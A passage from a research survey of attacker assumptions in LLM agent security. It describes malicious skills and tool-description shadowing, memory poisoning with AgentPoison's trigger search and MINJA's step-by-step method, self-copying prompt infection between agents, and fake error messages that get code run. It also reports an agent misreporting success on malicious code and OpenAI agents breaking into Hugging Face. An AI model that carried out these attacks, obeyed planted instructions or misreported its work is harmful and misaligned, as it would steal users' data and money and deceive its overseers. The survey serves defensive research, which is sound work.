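| 98,380 skills from two registries, January 2026 | pattern search, test runs and human review | 157 malicious (0.16%) |
| 2,857 ClawHub skills, early 2026 | security company's audit | 341 malicious (11.9%) |
| 67,453 ClawHub skills, 31 May 2026 | automated verdict | 206 malicious (0.3%), 25,504 suspicious (37.8%) |
| 33,563 builds of MCP servers, July 2026 | Island's scan | potential concerns in nearly half |

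The results differ so widely partly because the studies counted different things. A skill labeled suspicious may only have broad permissions, and a potential concern in an MCP server may be an honest mistake. Timing also matters, because the audit took place during the ClawHavoc campaign, in which twelve accounts published at least 1,184 malicious skills, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). By the end of May, ClawHub was checking skills before listing them. The drop from 11.9% to 0.3% therefore can't be read as a simple trend.

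These figures don't measure the chance that a user will install a malicious skill, because that also depends on how many people install each one. The ClawHavoc attackers inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills would appear above legitimate ones. At the time, anyone with an instruction file and an account more than a week old could publish on ClawHub, so the assumption that a stranger can publish a skill was clearly sound for that marketplace.

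### Whether this is ordinary supply-chain compromise

Software supply-chain attacks are much older than AI agents. An attacker gets malicious code into software the victim installs, and the code can then do whatever the victim's account allows. If hostile tools are just another example, security teams already know the remedies, and the attacker could do much the same harm without the agent.

Most of the known cases support this view. The extra line in postmark-mcp would have stolen just as much email from an ordinary program. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86.3% ask the user or agent to install conventional malware disguised as a prerequisite. Two accounts had published 81% of them. One skill that posed as a calculator contained almost the same code as a known malicious Python package, with a different address for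 the attacker's server.

Only 12 of the 703 skills (1.7%) targeted the agent's goals, identity or instructions instead of the computer. Guo and colleagues argue that these attacks have no counterpart in ordinary packages. Their argument is convincing for a skill that rewrites the agent's stated purpose, but less so for another of their examples, which makes the agent fetch and run the attacker's code at the start of every session. Malware has long done much the same by adding itself to a computer's start-up programs.

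Liu and colleagues found that 84.2% of the flaws they labelled were in the skills' written instructions and only 8.5% were in scripts. The two findings seem to conflict, but they are compatible because a fake prerequisite is also written in plain English. It is a new way of persuading the agent to install conventional malware.

The supply-chain argument does not apply to the GitHub and Azure DevOps attacks, where nobody installed anything hostile. It also does not cover shadowing. Suppose the tool that adds numbers runs on the attacker's server. As an ordinary web service, it would receive only two numbers. It has no code on the user's computer and no access to the mailbox, so isolating it further would not help. Its description can still make the agent redirect the user's email, because the agent reads that description and has permission to send mail.

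Security engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program that is tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Willison made the connection in April 2025, warning that a malicious server could override calls to a trusted one. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that text in some ClawHavoc skills made agents use their own legitimate tools to run malicious commands.

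A victim can estimate the possible damage from an ordinary package by looking at its permissions, but the damage from a tool description depends on everything else the agent can do. Connecting an email tool therefore gives more power to the author of every other connected tool, including tools the user approved before the agent had access to email. The difference is greatest for remote servers and tools confined to a small part of the system. It is much smaller for a skill whose scripts already run with the user's full permissions, because those scripts can steal files without having to persuade the agent to do it.

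Inspection is also harder because the harmful part may contain no code. In ClawHub's data, VirusTotal, which combines results from many antivirus programs, flagged 72.8% of the skills with a malicious verdict. NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which analyses instructions and permissions, flagged 6.8% of those skills but 75.3% of those with a suspicious verdict. All three scanners agreed on only 0.69% of the whole collection. Koc and colleagues conclude that a marketplace should not rely on a single scanner.

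TechRepublic's *Microsoft Flags MCP Tool Descriptions as Hidden AI Agent Attack Path* treats tool descriptions as part of an agent's software supply chain. This is a sensible way to organise checks, provided they cover the text as well as the code. A stored fingerprint of the description would reveal the change that Deadbugz makes after three calls. It would have missed postmark-mcp if the new version kept the old description, but a fingerprint of the package would have shown the code change. Users cannot inspect the code on a remote server, so they can only limit what the agent sends to the server.

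## Agent memory and messages between agents, 2024 to 2026

The first agent benchmarks, such as InjecAgent and AgentDojo, show an agent a malicious instruction and check what it does in the same session. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that they leave out attacks that take effect later. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that falsely says the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent with memory may save the claim as a preference and leak every later invoice too.

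A memory attack has to succeed at three steps, so its overall chance of success is

P = w · r · a

where w is the chance that the harmful text gets into memory, r the chance that the agent then retrieves it in a later session, and a the chance that the agent acts on it. Papers differ in which of these they take for granted. Ruan and colleagues, for example, begin with memory that already contains the text, which sets w to 1.

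### An attacker who can write to memory

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also sets w to 1. It studies agents that store past requests and the actions taken in response. For each new request, the agent retrieves the most similar records and uses them as examples. The attacker adds a few records that pair an ordinary request with a harmful action, such as a sudden stop by a driving agent. Each of these requests contains a short trigger phrase.

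The agent should retrieve the attacker's records when a request contains the trigger and ignore them otherwise. A program therefore searches for the trigger x that minimises

L_unique(x) + λ·L_compact(x)

Both terms measure distances between embeddings. L_unique falls as requests with the trigger move away from ordinary requests, and L_compact falls as requests with the trigger move closer to each other. λ sets the balance between them. When both terms are low, a request with the trigger has an embedding close to the attacker's records and far from everything else in memory. The search also looks for triggers that read naturally and make the harmful action likely.

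The table averages results over two language models and two types of retriever. Retrieval counts as successful only if every record the agent retrieves is poisoned.

| Agent | Records in memory | Records added | Retrieval success | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 23,000 | 20 | 81.2% | 57.5% |
| Question answering | 10,000 | 4 | 63.8% | 68.5% |
| Health records | 700 | 2 | 98.4% | 61.6% |

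The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80%, which matches the retrieval figure. But the attack led to the harmful outcome in 62.6% of cases across the three agents.

Chen and colleagues justify the attacker's write access to memory by arguing that an outside company may host the memory, or that the agent may draw on pages anyone can edit, such as Wikipedia. They also assume the attacker can see the embedding model's weights, though triggers built on one model often worked on others. The hardest requirement to meet is that the victim's own request must contain the trigger, because an attacker who can only add records has no obvious way to put it there.

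### An attacker who only asks questions

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, objected that attackers can often neither write to an agent's memory nor alter other people's requests. In their attack, called MINJA, the attacker has an ordinary user account, and the agent writes the harmful records itself. On a hospital agent that looks up patient data, it works like this:

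1. The attacker asks a normal question about patient A and adds a claim that A's data is now stored under patient B.
2. The agent repeats the claim at the start of its reasoning, looks up B and saves the question and the reasoning in memory.
3. The attacker asks again with less and less of the claim. The agent retrieves its earlier records, imitates them and fills in the missing part.
4. Eventually the memory holds normal-looking questions about A, each followed by reasoning that leads to B. When a doctor asks about A, the agent may retrieve these records and return B's data.

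Across three types of agent, 98.2% of attack queries produced a harmful record, and 76.8% of later questions about the victim led to the reasoning the attacker wanted. The success rate for those later questions ranged from 57.0% for patient identities to 98.9% for a shopping agent running on GPT-4o.

MINJA needs no trigger in the victim's request, but it needs the attacker and the victim to share a memory. Dong and colleagues say shared memory is common in existing agent frameworks and cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting. That setting lets OpenAI train on conversations, which is different from letting one customer's requests retrieve another's records. For systems with separate memories, they suggest that the attacker could hijack the victim's account. An attacker with that access can already read the victim's data, so the memory attack adds less. The assumption is sound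 for a hospital agent with one memory shared by staff, but it gives the attacker too much access for a personal assistant with a separate memory for each user.

### Memories that already contain legitimate records

An attack looks stronger when the agent has little else to retrieve. Chen and colleagues noticed this in 2024, when almost every attack they tried worked on a health-records agent that started with four records. They added 700 more to make the test harder.

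When Dong and colleagues raised the number of other users' ordinary queries from 25 to 100, attack success on patient identities fell from 68.9% to 31.1%. It fell from 95.6% to 88.9% on a second medical dataset and stayed near 98% for the shopping agent. They suggest that questions about patients are short and alike, so the agent often retrieves records about other patients instead of the attacker's records.

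Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, found a steeper fall in attack success. When the memory started empty, MINJA succeeded in 62% of cases on GPT-4o-mini and 53% on Llama 3.1 8B. When it already held six legitimate records, two of them about the victim, the rates were 6.7% and 0%. The attacker made only two queries before the test, whereas Dong and colleagues used 15 attack questions and repeated each with shorter and shorter claims, so the lower success rates reflect a smaller attack as well as a fuller memory.

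When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, success rose to 38% and 27%. The attacker had made four queries by then, so the agent may have been retrieving its entire memory of six legitimate records and four harmful ones. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be very difficult in a real hospital with millions of records, but they tested only one pair of patients and one question.

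*MEMSAD* (2026) tested a much larger memory of 1,000 entries, which it puts at the upper end of what deployed systems usually keep for each user. On a collection based partly on real questions and passages, the agent retrieved AgentPoison's records every time and MINJA's 58% of the time. These figures measure only r. That memory size is also typical of a single user's store, where an attacker with a separate account could not carry out MINJA.

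Many newer memory systems save selected facts or summaries instead of whole conversations. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that this weakens both AgentPoison and MINJA. Small changes in wording can break the match between AgentPoison's trigger and the stored record, and a summary may drop the reasoning that MINJA depends on. The paper also presents a new attack designed to survive the rewriting, so this protection may not last.

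Defences that check each record before saving it have had mixed results. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues had a model give every new record a trust score. The GPT-4o-mini version rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no memory. The Gemini 2.0 Flash version accepted 82 records, 54 of them malicious, and gave every one the highest possible score. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) describes an attack that such a check might miss even with a better model, because the stored records are harmful only in combination.

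### One poisoned tool result

Yang and colleagues tested a content injector, who needs neither write access nor an account on the victim's system. The agent works through up to 60 sessions of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and the attacker adds text to one tool result in one session. The attack counts as successful only if the agent, in a later session, does what the attacker wanted. The benchmark has 155 such session sequences. In 31 of them, the memory first takes in an average of 48 ordinary conversations, about 500 messages in all.

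All five memory systems tested were vulnerable, but to very different degrees. Tailoring the text to the memory system raised success by about 2% to 31%. To tailor it, an attacker has to know which system the victim uses and practise on a copy. The test also guarantees that the agent reads the text at least once, as AgentDojo does.

The harmful text can last because the original entry stays in memory, or because the agent acts on it and then saves an account of what it did, which creates a second entry with the same instruction. In that case, deleting the first entry still leaves the instruction in memory.

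The two earlier attacks therefore posed less of a threat under more realistic conditions, at least where the memory held relevant legitimate records or rewrote what it saved. But many more people could now attempt a memory attack, since writing one email that an agent reads may be enough. Assuming that an attack ends with the session is still sound for an agent that starts each session with nothing, but it limits the attacker too strictly for any agent that saves what it reads.

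*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) cites an attack on Google's Gemini, a deployed product, that made malicious instructions persist from one session to the next. The attack used delayed tool invocation, the kind of waiting instruction that Brodt and colleagues describe. The paper is a second-hand source for the attack and gives no success rate for it. It also misreports the 73% in the calendar study by Nassi and colleagues as a success rate. *SuperLocalMemory* recommends keeping memory on the user's own computer. This prevents outsiders from reaching the memory over a network, but the agent can still save a false claim that it read on a web page.

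### An instruction that copies itself

Systems with several agents often rest on another assumption, that messages from one's own agents are safe. The tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, in which every model obeyed a malicious command from another agent, cast doubt on it. Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, showed how a command could travel further. They built chains of agents in which only the first reads outside content. The attacker plants a text in an email, PDF or web page that tells each agent to drop its task, do a job suited to its role and repeat the text to the next agent. A theft of data takes three steps:

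1. The reading agent opens the document. It has no access to the company's database, but it copies the text into its message to the next agent.
2. The database agent follows the message, looks up internal records, adds them to the text and passes everything on.
3. The coding agent writes a program that sends the records to the attacker's server, and its code tool runs the program.

Every agent stays within its own permissions. Someone who checked each agent separately would find that the reading agent cannot reach private data and that the coding agent never opens outside documents. They would miss the danger, which is in the connection between the two agents.

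Lee and Tiwari tested GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 360 combinations of user request and attack text for scams, malware and manipulated content, and tested data theft separately. They compared attack text that copied itself with text that was only meant to reach the second agent. When all agents could read the whole conversation, self-copying raised success in the first three kinds of attack by about 14% on GPT-4o and 209% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For data theft in longer chains of agents, the text that didn't copy itself did slightly better, probably because it gave the agents less to do.

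Letting each agent see only part of the conversation cut the success of the self-copying text by about 20%. It had a much larger effect on the simpler text, which rarely got past the second agent. Limiting what agents see therefore helps, but it does not stop an instruction that each agent repeats.

The attack worked better on GPT-4o than on the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. When it failed on GPT-4o, it was usually because the model ignored the text. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often garbled the text or did nothing useful. This resembles the "security by incompetence" that Evtimov and colleagues later found in web agents.

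In a second experiment, groups of 10 to 50 agents talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. The infection took an average of 4.7 turns to reach every agent in a group of 10, and about 11 turns in a group of 50. Lee and Tiwari conclude that the infection spreads more efficiently in larger groups. But if each agent talks to one partner per turn, the number infected can double every turn, so a group five times as large should need far less than five times as long.

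The spread in this experiment also depended on memory. Each agent retrieved three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important a language model had rated them. GPT-4o rated the infectious text 1.94 out of 10 on average, and the infection died out after about three turns. When the text also included an instruction to rate it 10, GPT-4o did so every time and the infection spread. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) describes a related attack, Mind Viruses, in which infected agents persuade others to write a goal into their memories.

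Labelling each message with the name of the agent that sent it reduced attack success by only 5% on its own. Marking agents' messages with a special symbol stopped every attack until Lee and Tiwari adapted the text of their attacks, after which 76% succeeded. The two defences together stopped every attack. But Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand, and they acknowledge that automatically generated ones might do better.

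### Agents that refuse and systems that comply

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked the progress reports that agents send each other. Their attacker controls a web page or a file, and all the agents are benign. The user asks the system to read the page or file, which contains a fake error message saying that the contents can be viewed only by running them as a program. The reading agent passes the error on. The orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, treats it as a real technical problem and tells the coding agent to run the program.

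This is also a confused deputy problem. The attacker's request reaches the orchestrator as a status report from another agent, and the system recovers from real errors by acting on such reports.

Triedman and colleagues tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, with models from OpenAI and Google. They tried AutoGen with three ways of choosing which agent acts next. The table shows how often each system ran the attacker's program from a web page, with earlier prompt-injection texts, and when the user asked directly.

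| System | Fake error, published average | Fake error, mean of the models' rates | Earlier injection texts | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 66.8% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 64% | 69.8% | no result | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 58% | 76.5% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 52.5% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 48.5% | 0% | 50% |

The paper's headline range for web pages is 45% to 64%, but its AutoGen averages for web pages do not match the rates it gives for individual models. They match the rates for local files, so the web and local-file averages were probably swapped. The web attack on AutoGen seems to have been more effective than the headline range suggests.

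Triedman and colleagues' attack is an indirect prompt injection by the usual definition, because it uses a page that tells an agent to run a program, although they present it as distinct. The indirect prompt injections that they found almost never worked were fixed templates written for other systems. The comparison shows that an attack designed around the way agents handle errors works far better than generic wording, much as adaptive attacks work better against defences.

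The GPT-4o results show why testing each agent alone is misleading. Asked directly to run the malicious program, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never complied. Systems built on it nevertheless ran the program from the web page in 58% to 90% of trials. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and added a written warning, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce the program, so the file-reading agent wrote one, with a comment not to execute it. A third agent then executed it.

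These experiments used 2024 models on frameworks close to their default settings, and the team attacked no live service. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) found in their review, *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, that there is still less evidence on multi-agent systems than on single agents. But assuming that messages from one's own agents are safe clearly restricts the attacker too much if any of those agents reads outside content.

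Separate logs, like separate tests, can miss an attack that spans several agents. Li describes a leak in which one agent writes a file, a second reads protected data and a third sends it to an approved language-model service. Each log shows a routine action, so monitoring has to connect actions across agents. Li also wants messages between agents to record where their content came from. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of attacking a six-agent system and reports that four changes to the system's architecture cut the attack success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

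A commercial product had a similar flaw. In July 2026, Manifold Security reported that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, accepted forged clicks from other browser extensions as if the user had made them. Another extension could use this to start one of nine built-in tasks and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). If the user had let Claude act without asking, this happened silently. The other extension did not have to be an agent, but Claude accepted its request for much the same reason, because it came from inside the user's browser.

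### When the agents are the attackers

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents coordinated the attack over several days. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), there were roughly 700 agents, which were meant to be isolated from one another. The deployed agents were the attackers, so a threat model that assumes an outside attacker and a compliant agent does not describe the incident.

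## What real attackers have been seen to do, 2025 to 2026

Evidence about attacks on AI systems comes in four grades. In a laboratory demonstration, researchers attack a system they run themselves. In a demonstration on a live product, they use their own accounts to attack something other people use. Hostile content in circulation is a page, file or tool published with instructions or code meant to misuse an AI system. A confirmed victim is a person or organisation that lost something because an attack worked.

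A case can reach a later grade without passing through the earlier ones. EchoLeak worked on a live product, but no criminal is known to have used it. Many of the hostile web pages in circulation may never have worked against any system.

### Hostile instructions on public web pages

Public web pages are the easiest place to look for real attacks because anyone can search an archive of them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya et al., 2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections. The study added pages from two services that scan the internet, then reviewed all 31,206 matches. About half were real injections, and the rest were harmless, such as tutorials on prompt injection. In the Common Crawl data, roughly eight pages per million contained an injection.

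Google's threat-intelligence teams searched several editions of the same archive and checked the matches with Gemini, then with human reviewers. Two security companies reported on pages that their own monitoring had flagged, Palo Alto Networks in Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) and Forcepoint in Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (April 2026).

| Source | Sample | Judged malicious | Sophistication |
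|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses, mostly from October 2025 | no single share; 13 of 15,387 injections sought secrets | 54 templates account for 95% of cases |
| Google | 2 to 3 billion pages a month, November 2025 to February 2026 | no count, but a 32% rise over the period | low |
| Unit 42 | company monitoring, total not given; 12 cases described | 14.2% aimed to destroy data, 9.5% to get past AI moderation | mostly persuasive wording; one page with 24 attempts |
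| Sewani | ten pages | all ten | hidden text and fake system messages |

None of the four identifies a victim.

It is hard to label these pages malicious. Khodayari and colleagues class 8,894 injections as attempts to disrupt AI systems, but 8,469 of those are only instructions to output garbage, such as random numbers. The main targets are programs that copy websites in bulk, and a site owner might write the same instructions to keep those programs away. They also count 4,093 injections meant to stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material and 3,096 meant to make bots reveal themselves, with some injections in more than one category. Only 157 are meant to make the system run harmful commands.

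Sewani's list includes a request for a $5,000 payment, with steps for making it, but also a request for a poem about corn. A third page contains a request for a secret key and an instruction to the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest. At least one website appears in both companies' lists, so adding up the published cases would count some twice.

Site operators wrote 79.9% of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, while visitors' comments and posts accounted for 1.4%. On the open web, then, whoever plants an injection usually controls the whole page, though many of these operators are protecting their own content. Benchmarks such as WASP instead assume that the attacker is a visitor posting on someone else's site. The archive that Khodayari and colleagues searched leaves out mailboxes, calendars and most pages behind a login,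 so it can't show how often outsiders plant text there.

Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, presenting the pages in four formats and asking for a summary. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text, and the closed models complied in 5 of 800 runs. The rates were low partly because pages supplied as full HTML were too long for some models and caused errors in 20.3% of runs. The models had no tools to misuse, so the test did not measure how much damage a successful injection could do.

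Google found no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025. The 32% rise it reported shows growing interest, but it gave no count, so the rise could be a few dozen extra pages or many thousands.

### Pages that try to make money

In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page that advertised "military glasses" at a fake discount and contained 24 hidden or disguised instructions for an AI advertising reviewer to approve the page. Unit 42 said this was the first injection it had observed against such a system, and it knew of no confirmed success against a reviewer in actual use.

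*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that the security company Zscaler had found two campaigns targeting AI agents through web content. One site posed as documentation for a Python library and told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key with cryptocurrency. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative site. Both attackers manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages, a step that most benchmarks assume has already succeeded. SC Media adds that Zscaler linked the first attacker to ten code repositories connected with similar sites, all asking for small payments.

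Zscaler then ran its own agent on the sites, using 26 different models. Four of them made the $3 payment. Two others classified the fake DeBank site as legitimate, but only when they had no trusted reference for the real one. The campaigns put hostile content into circulation, but these payments came from Zscaler's own test.

According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), the campaigns caused financial losses. Mascellino reports no victims, and Zscaler's own test payments could easily be mistaken for losses, so the claim is unconfirmed and needs checking.

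### Injection tools for sale

In July 2026 Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* described tools on closed criminal forums that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing prompt injections. Subscriptions started at about $150 a month. One sample invitation contained instructions for the victim's assistant to upload data to the attacker and then delete the instructions. The invitation appeared in the recipient's calendar without anyone accepting it, much as in the calendar attack by Nassi and colleagues. No scanner on VirusTotal flagged a sample PDF containing a request for all the victim's spreadsheets, though Proofpoint doubted that an agent would process the text where the seller had put it.

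A criminal would need 50 payments of $3 to cover a month's subscription. If agents paid as often as the models in Zscaler's test (4 in 26), that would take 325 visits from agents that can spend money without asking anyone. Probably few agents could do that in mid-2026, but 325 visits is few enough that the scheme could quickly become profitable if more agents gain that ability.

The advertisements show that sellers expect to find buyers, but not that the tools work or that anyone has used them successfully. Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron said in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) that most reporting on prompt injection still came from research and speculation. In November, *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) noted that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation. Proofpoint guesses that criminals have little reason to change methods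 while deceiving people still works so well.

### The sceptical case

*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) warns against treating test scores as measures of danger. The paper is about criminals who use language models as tools, but much of its argument also applies to attacks on the models. A benchmark measures whether a model can carry out a particular harmful task, but risk also depends on how often the harm happens and how severe it is. How often it happens depends partly on whether criminals adopt the method, which is more likely if it cuts their costs, reaches more victims, requires less skill or evades defences.

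They give two examples of research that got ahead of what criminals were doing. The first is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in 2023, though ChatGPT's release in November 2022 should have led to a surge if the work of writing emails had been limiting phishing. An industry group's count fell suddenly after March 2023, which the group attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service, so cheap web addresses may have mattered more than fluent text. The second is adversarial images, which thousands of papers discuss. Lukošiūtė and Swanda found no documented case of a criminal using gradients to cause harm in a working system, much as Apruzzese and colleagues had reported earlier.

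Lukošiūtė and Swanda also asked GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for technical help with attacks, using 100 realistic requests. The models complied with 90% to 99% of the requests and answered 33% to 55% correctly. The researchers still rated the risk as moderate, because such help speeds up known techniques but doesn't enable a novice to carry out a whole attack. They said they would worry more about a freely available tool that automated the later stages of a ransomware attack, or a much more accurate open-weight model without safety training.

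For attacks on agents, later evidence has weakened part of this case. Criminals are clearly interested in prompt injection, and they distribute hostile tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* cites a report on the first half of 2026 in which the security company ESET counted thousands of malicious AI toolsets and tens of thousands of suspicious ones. The comparison with adversarial images also looks weaker now, since writing a paragraph of text for an injection takes less expertise than computing a gradient. But the main point, that success in tests is poor evidence of harm, still holds for prompt injection, because confirmed losses remain hard to find.

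One reply is that attacks go unnoticed. Searches for set phrases miss injections in other languages or unusual wording, which is why Khodayari and colleagues call their count a lower bound. A theft by a hijacked agent can also look like ordinary work in the logs. Another reply is that agents worth attacking are new. Google's teams say that compromised AI systems often could not carry out harmful actions reliably, and they expect more attacks as agents become more capable.

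Both replies are reasonable, but they explain the lack of reports better for some attacks than for others. A company may never learn that an assistant leaked a document, but a missing payment leaves a record. If agents were often losing large sums to strangers, some of their owners would probably have complained by now. Poor detection also doesn't show that hidden attacks exist, since reports would be just as rare if there were hardly any attacks.

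### AI as the attacker's labour

The sceptical case has weakened more where AI does the attacker's work. In October 2026, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* that criminals were selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen API keys, the passwords that programs use to buy access to a model. A week later, Markovic (2026) described in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* an AI agent that takes over models left open to the internet and uses them to steal login details and mine cryptocurrency.

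These cases weaken the assumption that money limits the attacker. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that AI costs about a thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks both can do. In one example, less than $2 of computing replaced over two hours of skilled work. An attacker with a stolen key doesn't pay even that. A threat model that sets the budget in dollars should account for how long the key's owner would take to notice the bill, and whether the provider limits the rate of requests.

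Expertise is becoming cheaper to buy, but criminals still seem to need specialists. In August 2026, Antipov described AI attack tools sold by subscription, with a headline price of $8 and an uncensored model (*Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия*). Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more offers to hire or partner with specialists who can use AI for crime. Criminals would have little reason to recruit these specialists if the tools had made expertise unnecessary.

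The time limit is weakening too, because an agent can keep working without a person at the keyboard. In the laboratory, automated attackers such as Nasr and colleagues' search already write and refine injections by themselves. The break-in at Hugging Face lasted days and had a confirmed victim, but the agents belonged to OpenAI, so the case shows that agents can sustain a real attack but isn't evidence that criminals have used them this way.

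Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026) found in June that criminals were mostly using AI to speed up routine tasks, such as drafting phishing messages, and were not adopting fully autonomous hacking as expected. The October reports suggest that some have since gone further but don't establish how many. Pogorelec reports a 67% rise in forum discussion of AI agents, but this doesn't show that more criminals are using them.

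### Powers seen and not seen

| Power that papers assume | Strongest evidence from real attackers |
|---|---|
| Publish a page that agents may read | thousands of pages with injections, many of them defensive or jokes |
| Get agents to find the page | manipulated search rankings in both Zscaler campaigns |
| Guess roughly what the agent is doing | fake programming documentation aimed at coding agents |
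| Reach an agent by email, PDF or calendar | generators for sale; otherwise demonstrations by researchers |
| Supply a tool or skill | malicious tools in circulation, including postmark-mcp, which probably had victims |
| Have AI do the work at someone else's expense | an agent that hijacks models and a tool run on stolen keys |
| Know the user's exact request or the system prompt | none in these reports |
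| Use gradients or hundreds of scored attempts to refine an injection | none in these reports |
| Plant a backdoor in a model's training data | none in these reports |

Refinement is hard to rule out, because a finished injection doesn't show how many drafts the attacker tested. Still, the attackers behind the pages found so far seem to get little feedback. Most of the pages reuse a few templates, and the glasses advertisement contains 24 versions of one request on a single page, perhaps because the attacker could not find out which would work.

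## How the chosen attacker steers research and standards

Nobody can test a system against every possible attacker, so each paper picks one or a few, and later papers often pick the same ones. Four reviews from 2026 counted these choices. Three of them, by Ling and colleagues, Baek and colleagues, and Chu (*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*), covered research on agent security. The fourth, *From Models to Services* by Zhou, Luo and colleagues, covered language models that companies sell as an online service.

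The counts show where researchers focus, and they depend on the selection rules. They don't show which attackers are most dangerous or most common.

| Review | Papers | How the reviewers chose them | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | 247, January 2023 to April 2026 | mainly about security, and involving something specific to agents, such as tools or memory | prompt injection in 142, memory poisoning in 24, coordination failures in 14 |
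| Zhou and colleagues | 120, 2020 to 2026 | experiments or formal analysis of models sold as a service | a user who can only send queries in 65 |
| Chu | 116, 2021 to April 2026 | leading venues, widely cited preprints, and recent preprints that filled a gap | 9 of 144 labels for slow attacks on the outer parts of agent systems |
| Baek and colleagues | 66, 2022 to 2026 | threats specific to agents, with a closer look at 22 experimental studies that released code or data | 16 of the 22 on single agents, 6 on several agents |

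### Which attackers get the attention

In the collection by Ling and colleagues, prompt injection appears about six times as often as memory poisoning and ten times as often as coordination failures, in which one agent's error or compromise spreads through the messages and tasks it passes on. A paper can count toward more than one of these categories. The collection has 200 papers on single-agent systems and 47 on multi-agent systems. The multi-agent share rose from 9.5% in 2024 to 24.0% in 2025, then was 17.3% in the first four months of 2026.

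The true imbalance is probably larger, because Ling and colleagues left out papers on prompt injection that did not involve an agent. But a low count doesn't prove that researchers neglected a topic, since few agents kept memories or worked with other agents in 2023, and there was less to attack. Ling and colleagues also distinguish a topic's popularity from the strength of its evidence and from its importance in real deployments. They found 93 papers on web browsing and 28 on healthcare, where a hijacked agent could do more harm.

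Chu sorted papers by the part of the system under attack and by how long the attack takes, which gives 28 combinations. Six of these cover slow attacks on coordination between agents, on outside suppliers or on governance. Slow attacks build up over several sessions or are built into the model. These six combinations received 6.3% of the labels, compared with the 21% an even spread would have given them. The finding is stronger because the share was this low even after the selection rules let in 26 recent papers for covering thinly studied areas. Chu's claim that the most severe threats are in these areas is weaker, because one person assigned all the labels and severity is a matter of judgement. The survey also reports that no benchmark tests attacks across sessions, but MemoryDojo now does so, with up to 60 sessions per agent.

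Researchers now tend to assume that the attacker knows less about the target system. Of the 22 experimental studies that Baek and colleagues examined closely, five assume white-box access. Four of those five date from 2024 and none from 2026. This shift brings research closer to what outsiders can usually see, though "black-box" is still used loosely. One black-box study lets its attacker intercept messages between agents, which few outsiders could do.

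### The provider as attacker

A customer who rents a model cannot see which model answers or how many hidden tokens it uses, and the provider can read everything the customer sends. Zhou and colleagues found that 20 of 50 defences treat the provider, or a company reselling its service, as the attacker. Only 6 of the 70 attack and measurement studies do. Three of the six reconstruct text from embeddings held by a storage company, and two examine providers that misreport what they serve.

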